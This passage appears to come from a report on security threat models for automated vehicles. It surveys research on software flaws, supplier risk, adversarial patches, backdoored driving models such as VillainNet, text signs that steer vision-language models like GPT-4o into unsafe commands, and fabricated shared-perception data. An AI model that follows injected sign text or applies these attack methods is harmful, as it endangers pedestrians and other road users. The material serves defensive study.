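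The consequences of a software flaw depend on the system around it. Researchers at Télécom SudParis scanned the operating systems that carmakers use, according to Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026). They counted 1,203 known flaws in Automotive Grade Linux, 56 in QNX Neutrino, which has a safety certificate, and eight in Eclipse S-CORE, a much smaller system. They then tried one attack on three platforms. It shut down a service on Red Hat's system and on Tesla's software but failed on Android Automotive, probably because Android changes its port numbers. All the tests used software containers on a laboratory bench, without the manufacturers' own kernels or hardware protections, so they don't show that the attack would work on a Tesla in traffic.

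Flaws can also enter many cars through shared components, such as libraries, the ready-made code that developers build into their own programs. Basu and colleagues scanned 20 open-source projects connected with automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries. Several projects used the same ones. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also found vulnerable libraries in open-source driving software, including Apollo, Openpilot and Autoware. Competing manufacturers also buy the same chips, so a flaw in one chipmaker's firmware can affect hundreds of thousands of cars of different brands, as the Polish magazine CHIP points out.

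*An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025) examined 180 software flaws in automotive systems-on-chip (single chips that hold a computer's main parts) and found long delays in patching them. David Brumley, a security professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs a security company, doubts that regulation has changed much. He said in Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) that manufacturers he has spoken to treat UN Regulation No. 155 as a report to write rather than a reason to act.

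The 413 flaws are a good reason for a threat model to include servers and apps, which the industry standard leaves out of scope. The percentages are a poor basis for rating risk, though, because they count every flaw once, whether it exposes one customer's account or a whole fleet. In December 2024, for example, researchers revealed that location data from around 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online through one supplier's credentials.

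### What an attacker inside the car can do

Counts of vulnerabilities mostly measure the ways into a vehicle's systems. To study what an attacker can do once inside, some researchers assume that the break-in has already happened, which is called a post-compromise threat model. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used one in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* to compare attacks on small robot vehicles. Their attacker knows everything about the driving model and can read, change and delay data passing between camera, model and motors, but can't alter the hardware and tries to avoid attention.

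Nguyen and colleagues used two vehicle platforms that follow a track using one camera. A neural network uses each image to predict a point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller converts that point into a steering command. The measurements below come from the more powerful platform, a Yahboom X3. They ran each attack ten times, and in each run the vehicle drove normally for 5 seconds and under attack for 8 seconds. Steering deviation is the difference from the average steering value without an attack.

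| Attack | Steering deviation (mean ± standard deviation) | Increase in processing time | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – | – |
| Replace the steering command | 0.723 ± 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Alter the image in ten small steps (PGD) | 0.419 ± 0.163 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Substitute a synthetic image | 0.342 ± 0.072 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Project false lane lines onto the road | 0.274 ± 0.125 | −6.5% | −4.0% |
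| Alter the image in one step (FGSM) | 0.272 ± 0.113 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| Add noise to the image | 0.196 ± 0.048 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Drop camera frames | 0.083 ± 0.056 | 25.3% | 74.8% |
| Delay camera frames | 0.067 ± 0.029 | 1,317% | 75.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each type of attack leaves a recognisable pattern. Replacing the steering command barely affects the computer's workload, so a monitor that detects only overload would miss it. Dropping frames slows the system but hardly changes the steering. These patterns could help a designer choose what to monitor, but the researchers did not build or test a detector, and an attacker who knew about one could try to disguise the pattern.

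The largest effect, the deviation caused by replacing the steering command, is also the least certain. It varied so much between runs that it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and its size depends on which command the attacker chooses. The increase in processing time from delayed frames is marked as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−1,104% to 3,738%). PGD added an enormous processing load because the attack ran on the vehicle's own computer. An attacker who prepared the images elsewhere would not slow the car in the same way.

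The projected lane lines caused about the same deviation as FGSM, even though they require neither the full knowledge of the model nor the software access that FGSM does. Three of the attacks from inside the computer had larger average effects on the steering, but an attacker beside the track could still considerably disturb a vehicle with one camera and no defences without breaking into its computer.

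These robots travelled at 1–2 metres per second, which limits what they can show about road vehicles. If the frame rate falls by 75% from the usual 30 frames per second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels about 27 centimetres between images, while E, at 10 metres per second, would travel 1.3 metres. With the braking used in the crossing example, the robot would stop in 0.4 metres and E in 10 metres. A delay that hardly affects a robot could therefore seriously affect E.

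A full-size automated vehicle also has defences that the robots lacked, such as lidar and radar to check the camera, so some of the attacks might fail against it. Nguyen and colleagues simulated network disruption inside the vehicle's software and measured steering and timing, but not collisions or departures from the lane. Their experiments can identify effects that a threat model should consider, but they cannot be used to rate the impact on a road vehicle. They also provide no evidence about the feasibility of an attack, because the attacker starts inside.

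### When the supplier is the adversary

A manufacturer or supplier can attack a vehicle without breaking in, because it writes the software, knows the design and may hold the keys that sign updates. Ordinary threat analysis is awkward to apply here. Under the attack-potential method, if a manufacturer's own expert needs up to a month to prepare a harmful update, the attack scores 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, and none for knowledge, access or equipment, which the company already has. The total of 10 means high feasibility, and it would be much the same for any manufacturer. The method doesn't score whether a company would carry out the attack or could be forced to, which is what distinguishes a trustworthy company from a dangerous one.

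The US government has answered this question by looking at who controls the company. The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, finalised in January 2025, restricts certain connectivity hardware and certain software for connectivity and automated driving if they have a sufficient link to China or Russia, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule*. The rule also bars manufacturers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control from selling connected cars without authorisation. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030.

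The Commerce Department argues that these companies might have to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States, as Isidore reported for CNN in *Polestar says the Commerce Department is banning US sales of its cars* (2026). This argument does not depend on finding a flaw in a car, because a supplier under legal pressure could add a harmful function later, in an update with a valid signature.

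Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can make exceptions by authorising a particular company, and since June 2026 it has also had a registry of approved suppliers. *General Authorization 3* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that a manufacturer may use a listed supplier's listed hardware or software without applying for its own authorisation. The manufacturer has to declare the product and monitor the registry for changes. In a threat model, the registry extends the trust boundary only to a supplier's listed products.

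On 25 June 2026 Polestar announced that the bureau had refused it authorisation to sell cars from model year 2027 onwards. The company repeated this in a securities filing on 3 September, according to DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026). Polestar is a Swedish brand, but the Chinese carmaker Geely and its chairman, Li Shufu, own most of it. Geely also owns Volvo Cars, which had confirmed its authorisation on 26 May, according to Automotive Logistics's *US Department of Commerce denies Polestar authorisation under Connected Vehicle Rule*.

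Kothari reports in *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out* that Polestar argued in a letter to dealers that its Polestar 3 is essentially the same car as the Volvo EX90 and uses the same software. Both come off the same production line in South Carolina. In August the company said that Commerce had still not explained the refusal.

Others dispute Polestar's account. DeMattia's *NJ Dealer Claims Polestar Intentionally Quit The U.S* reports Senator Bernie Moreno as saying that Volvo had followed a demanding list of requirements and that Polestar chose not to. A dealer has sued Polestar, alleging that it had been planning for two years to leave the American market and used the rule as an excuse. Polestar did not appeal against the refusal.

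If the two cars do run the same software, a technical inspection can't explain the different decisions. Geely's ownership can't explain them either, since it applies to both companies. The decisions may depend on who can change the software later, who can see the data, or what each company promised, all of which matter to a threat model. Without the bureau's reasons, outsiders can't check whether it was right to treat the companies differently.

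The same problem arises with robotaxis. Zeekr, another Geely company, builds the base vehicle for Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi. According to TheBlaze's opinion column *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026), Waymo says that the cars arrive from China without connectivity hardware or self-driving sensors, and that Zeekr can't communicate with them or send them updates. Waymo also says that its vehicle platforms undergo rigorous security audits. The column asks whether anyone independent has examined the complete vehicle, including the control units for braking and the battery.

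If Waymo's approach works as described, it removes the supplier's remote access. It would not remove harmful code that was installed in a brake controller before the car left the factory and set to activate at a certain date or speed. Finding such code would require inspecting the control units, and even a thorough inspection could miss a well-hidden trigger. Trained driving models can also contain backdoors, which are harder to find because they aren't written as readable code.

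## Attack surface: the learned driving software

A backdoor in a trained model belongs to a wider class of weaknesses that involve no programming error. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the rule by which E's software recognises a pedestrian. It adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives the right answer for nearly all of its example images. The finished model also produces an answer for every other image a camera could deliver, and some of those answers are wrong. An attacker who finds an image the model gets wrong can cause an error even though the code has no faulty line to correct. Retraining may remove one error but leave others. Counts of software flaws, such as the 413 in the Gothenburg study, therefore tend to leave out this part of the attack surface.

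An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In the simplest case, the attacker starts with an image *x* that the model *f* correctly classifies as *y*, and looks for a change *δ* such that

*f(x + δ) ≠ y, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

The second condition keeps the change below a limit *ε*, usually set so low that a person wouldn't notice the change. FGSM and PGD, two of the attacks on robot cars described earlier, search for changes of this kind. On a real road, an attacker rarely controls individual pixels and instead puts a printed pattern, called a patch, on a sign, the road surface or the back of a van. People may notice the patch, but it has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light.

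### Ways to reach a model

| Stage | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples the model learns from | The data store, or the places where cars collect data | Images that train E's detector to ignore people beside a van with a certain sticker |
| Stored model | The weights | A development server, a supplier or the update system | An altered detector in E's next update |
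| Run-time input | What the sensors pick up | The road | A patch on the parked van |

The effect of an attack on the driving software depends on which component it targets. An attack on perception can hide the pedestrian or make the software detect one who isn't there. An attacker could mislead prediction by driving a real car in an unusual way, so that E's software expects it to turn when it is about to go straight on. An attack on planning makes E choose a dangerous path. If the software includes a vision-language model, an attacker can also influence its output with words on a sign.

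Early research concentrated on perception. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in automated vehicles. More than 86% of the work concerned perception, mostly cameras, and none concerned prediction or planning.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as where the attack takes place. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate which changes to an image will push the output in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, but can try inputs and observe the outputs, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope it transfers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed were white-box.

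That assumption is realistic for an open-source model but much less so for one that a company keeps secret. Under the attack-potential method, that difference alone can lower an attack's feasibility rating from high to low.

### Backdoors from training

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small coloured square, appears in its input. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

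An attacker may not need access to the training data. *Bait and Switch* (2020) describes an attack on a system that keeps learning from images it collects on the road. The attacker placed billboards near traffic lights in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the model learned a false association from them. Its accuracy across the simulated city's traffic lights fell to 84% when the attacker altered the surroundings of 3 lights, and to 35% with 37. Backdoors can also affect prediction. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) disguised the triggers as realistic data and found that existing defences did little against them.

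In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) made a backdoor harder to find by confining it to one part of a supernet. A supernet is a large model that can contain up to 10¹⁹ smaller networks, called subnetworks, which share one set of weights. A car could switch between subnetworks as conditions change. In a storm it drives slowly and has time to run a large, accurate subnetwork, while at higher speed in sunshine it needs a faster one.

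Because the subnetworks share weights, an ordinary backdoor spreads to nearly all of them, and a defender can find it by testing any affected subnetwork. VillainNet prevents this spread during training by penalising the backdoor more heavily in subnetworks that differ more from the target. An attacker could then plant a backdoor that works only in the subnetwork a car uses in storms.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested the method on two supernets, using a set of everyday images and a set of German road signs. They report a success rate of about 99%, but on road signs it ranged from 75% to 99.6%, depending on the target. In the comparison subnetworks, the trigger worked on fewer than 7% of road signs in all but one case. The targeted subnetworks still classified 94–96% of unaltered signs correctly, so their accuracy on those signs did not reveal the attack.

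To estimate how much work detection takes, the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks for each of 12 versions of the attack. Depending on the version, between 4 and 67 of the 1,000 showed the backdoor clearly enough to count as detectable. A defender who tested subnetworks at random would therefore need to examine between 15 and 250 to find one. The average across versions is 66, hence the reported 66-fold increase in work. A few very well-hidden backdoors raise that average, and for half of the versions the number was below 30. A manufacturer could also do better than chance by testing the subnetworks that its cars use.

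The attacker needs to know the supernet's structure and how the car chooses between subnetworks. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get in through a pretrained model that companies share, a dishonest employee, or malware on the training servers. A "success" in their results means that the model mislabelled an image, since their experiments did not involve a vehicle or a driving simulator.

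### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

An attack matters to a threat model if it has a system-level effect, meaning that it changes what the vehicle does on the road. An error in a learned model may not have such an effect. Suppose nothing blocks E's view, but a patch can hide a pedestrian from its camera. If the patch works while E is between 40 and 20 metres away and then fails, the detector is wrong for 20 metres, but E still stops with 5 metres to spare. If the pedestrian steps out when E is 20 metres away and the patch works until E is 12 metres away, the detector is wrong for only 8 metres, but E hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. A success rate measured on the detector alone would make the harmless attack look stronger.

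In 2022, Shen and colleagues found that most researchers had not measured this effect. Only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences they assessed (25.4%) had been tested at system level. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most popular subject, the share was 7.4%. By contrast, all the comparable research on attacking drones had included such tests. One obstacle was that a suitable test vehicle could cost $250,000.

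Shen and colleagues tested three published attacks that hide stop signs, using a simulated car with object detection, tracking, planning and control. They ran the tests in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. All three attacks worked very well against the detector, and the strongest hid the sign in more than 90% of the images taken within 10 metres. But two of the attacks never made the car run the stop sign, and the strongest did so only at 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), the lowest speed tested.

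The car still stopped because it had detected the sign from further away, before the attack took effect, and its tracking software keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it. At 10 miles per hour, the strongest attack hid the sign for so many images in a row that the tracker deleted it. To check the simulation, the researchers compared its detection results with those from 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. This supports the simulated detections, but it doesn't test whether a real car would have stopped.

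*AD²* (2026) says that attack researchers still rarely use closed-loop tests, in which the car's movements determine what its sensors pick up next. Its own closed-loop tests in CARLA show that attacks don't always turn out weaker under these conditions. Disturbing only some of the camera images made the driving significantly worse.

### False stops and false turns

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared how three complete driving programs respond to attack. They took the programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for software that drives a simulated car, and used the submitted code and weights unchanged.

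Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, contain a model that turns camera images into waypoints, the points the car should pass through next. A controller converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration. Both programs also have GPS-based rules that make them ignore the waypoints if these lead too far from the next point on the planned route, and steer towards that point instead. The third program, Rails, has a model that outputs driving commands directly.

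The attacker in this study knows the weights of the camera model but not the rest of the program, and can't alter GPS or lidar data. They place patches at a chosen location and can't change them afterwards. Some patches were meant to stop the car, and others to steer it into the opposite lane on a straight road or make it miss a right turn.

| Program | Stopping patch | Steering patches | Steering patches with the rules switched off |
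|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Car kept to its lane | Car left its lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Car kept to its lane | Car kept to its lane |
| Rails | Car stopped | No result reported | No result reported |

The stopping attack worked on all three programs. It worked against TCP in each of three trials, but a patch of random noise had no effect on TCP, and neither did a patch designed without accounting for the simulator's lighting.

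The steering patches changed the direction that the models produced, but the cars didn't follow it. TCP left its lane only after the researchers switched off its rules. NEAT still made its turn with its rules off, probably because of its controller. The researchers also replaced the model's direction with a constant value to imitate an attack that fully controls that output. Both cars stayed on course while the rules were active and left their lanes once the rules were off, so better patches alone would not have been enough at these locations. On TCP, the GPS rules make a steering attack impossible at no fewer than 30% of the locations in the simulated town. The study doesn't establish how often an attack would work at the others.

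False stops probably carried over from one program to another because a stationary car hasn't left its route, so the GPS rules have nothing to correct. A designer could add a rule that overrides unexplained stops, but it might also make the car drive on when the camera model has detected a real person. A false stop can itself cause the rear-end collision or the blocked junction described earlier. An attacker can exploit a car's caution through the way it behaves towards other vehicles as well as through its camera.

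The study reports outcomes from a few runs rather than success rates, all in one simulated town. The researchers also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attacker's task easier. The three programs date from 2021 and 2022, and the competition entries they came from date from 2019 to 2023. All three use cameras without lidar, and as far as Wong and colleagues know, no real vehicle uses them. An independent check would probably help newer vehicles too, but it has to use data that the attacker can't also control. A GPS rule, for example, offers little protection against someone who can falsify the GPS signal.

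More recent work suggests that steering attacks can succeed under other conditions. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim and displays a patch on their own car that changes with the victim's position. In CARLA, this led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also ran the attack on a DonkeyCar, a small model car. This attacker is much more capable than the one in the Carnegie Mellon study, who leaves a fixed patch by the road. A rule that keeps the car to its planned route, like TCP's, would be an obvious defence to test against the attack.

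*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against newer planners that generate possible paths and choose among them. On one recorded drive, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. No patch made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way. This fits the finding that large steering errors are hard to cause, but an attack can be dangerous without them because the car can still hit something ahead. The planner that resisted the patches best had trained on deliberately varied data, but it remained highly vulnerable to direct changes to the digital image.

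### What happened when researchers tested production cars

Production cars are harder to study because manufacturers keep their software secret. Researchers have mostly tested traffic-sign recognition, which displays its result on the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on such a system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car in real driving conditions.

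A larger test suggests that the threat is much smaller. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. The attacks were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The researchers developed them on publicly available recognition models, then tested whether they also worked on the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, source model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time against a particular car's recognition of a particular sign, so the low average doesn't mean that every car is safe.

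One likely reason is that the cars remember a sign once they have detected it, and keep it in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed every time the car could detect it, while one who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. In a simplified version of the researchers' mathematics, suppose the car has *n* independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works each time with probability *p*:

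*Probability of hiding a real sign = pⁿ*

*Probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the car has 20 chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds at every chance in only 12% of cases, while an attack that fakes a sign only 10% of the time succeeds at least once in 88%. Real detections a moment apart are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but faking a sign would never be harder than hiding one. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of earlier detections, the success rates of some published attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

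A later test of fake signs fits this explanation. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that the software classifies as stop or speed-limit signs. They tested the patterns on production cars from two leading brands, with a success rate of 97%. The rise from 6.67% to 97% doesn't show that production cars became easier to attack, because this attack creates signs while the earlier ones hid them, and the attack method, car models and sign positions also differed.

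In real-car tests, Ma and colleagues judged success by what the dashboard displayed. They tested braking separately, on a simulation platform that Shen and colleagues had developed. In simulation, the fake signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks they compared never did. These results don't show that a production car would brake. Sign recognition in a car with a human driver is also a different target from a robotaxi, which may have a detailed map to check the sign against.

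### Written signs as commands

The patterns in these attacks mean nothing to a human reader. If the driving software contains a vision-language model, an attacker can use ordinary words instead. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied signs with messages such as "Proceed". The attacker in this study can't touch the vehicle or examine the model's weights, but can send the model test questions and knows the developer's standing instructions to it.

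The main driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action, such as braking. The researchers digitally inserted signs into recorded street scenes. They also put printed signs in front of a small robot car while another robot blocked its path. The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's intended command. Its street-scene results come from scenes that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

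| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded street scenes | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Recorded street scenes | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

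Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rates on GPT-4o to the model's better text recognition, which means that an improvement in the model's ability made this attack easier. The attack's effect on InternVL is smaller than its success rate suggests, because InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer in a third of the street scenes even without a sign.

The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance, though colour could also change the result. DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians when one sign read "Proceed", but chose to drive on when the same word appeared in different colours. The attack also worked with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. In one robot test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed, so the model gave the wrong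 command even though it had detected the obstacle.

These percentages count commands rather than collisions. The study's only closed-loop simulation involved a drone, and a false "Safe to land" sign diverted it to a dangerous roof in 92% of runs. The researchers tested no commercial vehicle and used general-purpose models that were not specially trained for driving. Newer models may respond differently.

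Burbano and colleagues argue that a car should judge whether a written instruction is appropriate to the situation. The car can't ignore all text, because road workers use written signs to direct traffic around hazards. It also can't accept signs only from people it has authenticated, since anyone might have a good reason to warn it.

A designer can also limit what the model's answer can change. E could use the model for hints rather than control, as Waymo's cars do, and act on those hints only to slow down. A sign that reads "Proceed" then couldn't make E drive at the pedestrian, though a sign that reads "Stop" could still hold it at the junction.

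## Attack surface: other vehicles and the data they share

Messages from other cars are harder to discount than the text on a printed sign, which a careful designer can treat as a hint. They can reach every equipped vehicle within several hundred metres, whereas a sign can mislead only the cars that pass it. They also carry signatures that the receiver can verify, and they are most useful where the receiver can't check their content with its own sensors, such as when a van blocks its view of a crossing.

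### What cars share today

Engineers expect cooperation between vehicles to develop in three stages, according to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026). Cars first share their position, speed and heading, along with warnings of events such as crashes and roadworks. They then share what their sensors detect, which is called collaborative perception. Finally, they share what they plan to do, so that they can agree on which car merges or crosses first.

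Only the first stage is in everyday use. Todisco and colleagues say more than 2 million cars sold in Europe have the usual short-range radio, but they describe deployment there as still in its infancy. Most of these cars appear to be Volkswagens, since Neacsu reports in *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* that the company has produced around 2.3 million such cars.

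The messages already affect how some cars drive. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* describes an assistance system that can slow the car for the end of a traffic queue before the queue comes into view. The system can also use messages to control acceleration during assisted lane changes on motorways. A false queue warning could therefore slow such a car.

Vehicle sensor sharing is still at the demonstration stage. 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, reports in *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation* a first on-road test in which two vehicles shared sensor data, triggering a warning about a crossing pedestrian. In March 2026 the supplier Aptiv presented a proof of concept in which one car's sensor data feeds another car's driver assistance and could support automatic emergency braking. ETSI is substantially revising its standard for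 perception messages.

Safety ratings may speed this up. According to 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), China's new-car assessment programme is exploring warnings triggered by radio messages for 2027, and its European counterpart is considering functions that intervene in the driving as part of its roadmap for 2029.

A threat model for a car on sale now should therefore cover false positions and false warnings. False perception data is mainly a future risk, and designers can address it more easily while the message formats are still changing.

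### A valid signature on a false message

Digital signatures protect the messages that cars exchange. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes the North American system, which gives every enrolled vehicle a set of short-lived certificates. The car signs each message with its current certificate, and receivers verify the signature before they act. Someone without a certificate can't produce a message that passes, and receivers can use timestamps to detect messages that were recorded and sent again. Cars also change certificates regularly, which makes them harder to track.

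None of this shows whether a message is true. A compromised car, or one with tampered sensors, still holds valid certificates, which makes it an insider.

Researchers who study today's status messages use a standard set of attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) takes five from VeReMi, a public dataset. The attacking car repeats one fixed position, adds a constant offset to its true position, makes up a new position for every message, makes up its speed, or sends correct data late. Random values are easy to suspect because no real car moves so erratically. A constant offset keeps the movement plausible. Late data was correct when measured, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 10 metres during a one-second delay.

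The industry knows that a secure message can still be false. The European consortium C2C-CC counts the reliability of a message's content as part of trust, and defines exactly when a car may send a hazard warning. These rules make warnings from uncompromised cars consistent, but a compromised car can ignore them.

The same gap opens at the crossing once cars share what they detect. Suppose an intruder controls the software that compiles A's reports. A's lidar detects the pedestrian standing behind the van, but A's report lists the van with nothing behind it. The report has a valid signature and a correct timestamp. If the company has drawn its trust boundary around its own four cars, E doesn't check the content of A's report. B, which belongs to somebody else, reports the pedestrian. E is 25 metres away and has two authentic messages that contradict each other.

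A's denial cancels B's report under the unanimity rule described earlier but has no effect under the single-report rule. If B left the side street a few seconds earlier, however, A is the only witness, and E gets the wrong answer under either rule.

A deliberate omission is also hard to prove. Honest cars don't report everything they detect, because long messages would overload the radio channel. Todisco and colleagues explain that ETSI's draft revision from early 2026 prioritises the objects about which information is most valuable and lets the number reported depend on the available capacity. A pedestrian about to step into the road should rank high, but a missing entry could mean that A's sensors missed the pedestrian, that its software ranked them too low, or that A lied. If A also had to report which areas it had found empty, B could contradict that report.

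### Inventing and erasing objects

Later studies of attacks on shared perception build on the threat model in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023). The attacker in this model controls at least one participating vehicle, including its sensors and software, and can send any data from it, but can't break the cryptography or take over the honest vehicles nearby. Zhang and colleagues assume that controlling every car around a victim on a busy road is too expensive and impractical, and the defence depends heavily on this assumption. They leave out attacks on the sensors, such as false laser pulses or GPS signals.

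They also assume white-box knowledge of the perception model. This assumption is more realistic when cars share a model than for a single car with secret software, because the attacker can study the copy in their own car.

The attacker tries either to add an object that isn't there or to remove a real one, at a chosen place near the victim. Most of the tests used simulated traffic with three to five connected cars, one of which was the attacker. The paper's introduction gives the number of scenarios as 211, while its evaluation describes 300 for each of the two goals. These are the success rates in simulation:

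| What the cars share | Adding a false object | Removing a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar points (early fusion) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features (intermediate fusion) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections (late fusion) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Late fusion almost completely prevented removal because the victim kept any box that even one car reported, which is the single-report rule from the crossing. With intermediate fusion, a neural network blends all the cars' features before it detects anything, so A's false features can outweigh B's true ones, and the disagreement never appears in E's list of objects. E's designers could not fix this with a better voting rule, because the pedestrian is lost before there are any objects to vote on.

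Zhang and colleagues leniently counted an added object as a success if any box the victim detected overlapped the chosen place at all. They were stricter about removal, which succeeded only if no detected box overlapped the object. Most tests used vehicles, but pedestrians were easier to remove because they reflect few laser pulses and the detector detects them with lower confidence even without an attack.

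To test whether the attacks could affect driving, the researchers took three cars with lidar, GPS and radio to MCity, a test site built like a small town. They recorded eight scenarios, added the attacks to the data and replayed it using Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In one scenario, the victim was turning right on a green light while the attacker waited on another road. The attacker faked a car crossing the victim's path. The false car appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped for it.

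In another scenario, the victim pulled out from a parking place while the attacker hid a car approaching from behind. The attack worked for the first 45 frames and failed in the last five, too late for the victim to avoid the car, and Apollo reported a collision. These results link false data to a wrong manoeuvre, but the collision happened in software, and the recorded cars couldn't react to what the victim did.

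### Checking one car's view against another's

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence. Each car maps the area around it, marking every part as free, occupied or unknown, and shares the map with the other cars. Each receiver merges the maps, marks as unknown any place where one map shows free space and another shows an obstacle, and compares the result with the list of detected objects. The defence treats a detected car as suspicious if the merged map shows that area as free. It also treats an occupied patch of road as suspicious if the system has detected nothing there.

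At the crossing, E can detect that something is wrong however A marks the space behind the van, provided that B is honest and has a clear view. If A marks the space as free, its map conflicts with B's. If A marks it as occupied to avoid that conflict, the merged map shows something behind the van that is missing from E's list, and the second comparison flags the mismatch.

E still can't determine which report is false. Its own map shows the space as unknown, and two conflicting reports give no majority. The safe response is to slow to 8 metres per second, a speed at which E doesn't depend on either report. But this lets A slow E down at any time by disputing B's map.

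The check detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3%, according to the paper's summary. The paper's detailed results for the simulated scenarios are lower, between 81% and 84% for each type of attack. A complete check took 92 milliseconds, in which E would travel less than a metre.

The check is weak at detecting missing pedestrians because it ignores small conflicts, and a person occupies much less ground than a car. It found 38.2% of these errors with 13.9% false alarms, if the paper's text is right and the labels on these two figures are swapped. It found a similar share of missing vehicles, but that share includes ordinary detection errors far from any car, so it can't be compared directly with the 91.5%. The higher rate of false alarms is still a disadvantage, because the operator of a car that often slows for nothing has a reason to switch the check off.

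The defence fails if no honest car can see the place under attack. This was rare in the simulated scenarios, where honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. However, those scenarios were designed to include several connected cars. On a road where few cars share their perception, E will often depend on a single car's view of a place.

### Small shifts that add up

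If a defence flags only large conflicts in the shared data, an attacker can still introduce small ones. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), the attacker makes a real car appear slightly out of place, without adding or removing any objects.

The occupancy check ignored conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. If A invents such a car on an empty road, the conflict covers the whole car. If A shifts a real one half a metre sideways, the false position covers only a narrow strip of road that is really free:

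*Invented car: 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 square metres*

*Shifted car: 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres*

The invented car triggers the alarm, but the shifted one doesn't. Lowering the threshold would help catch the shifted car, but data from honest cars doesn't match exactly either. Their lidars don't all scan at the same instant, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 1 metre in a tenth of a second. The software can correct for most of this, but the threshold has to allow for the remaining error.

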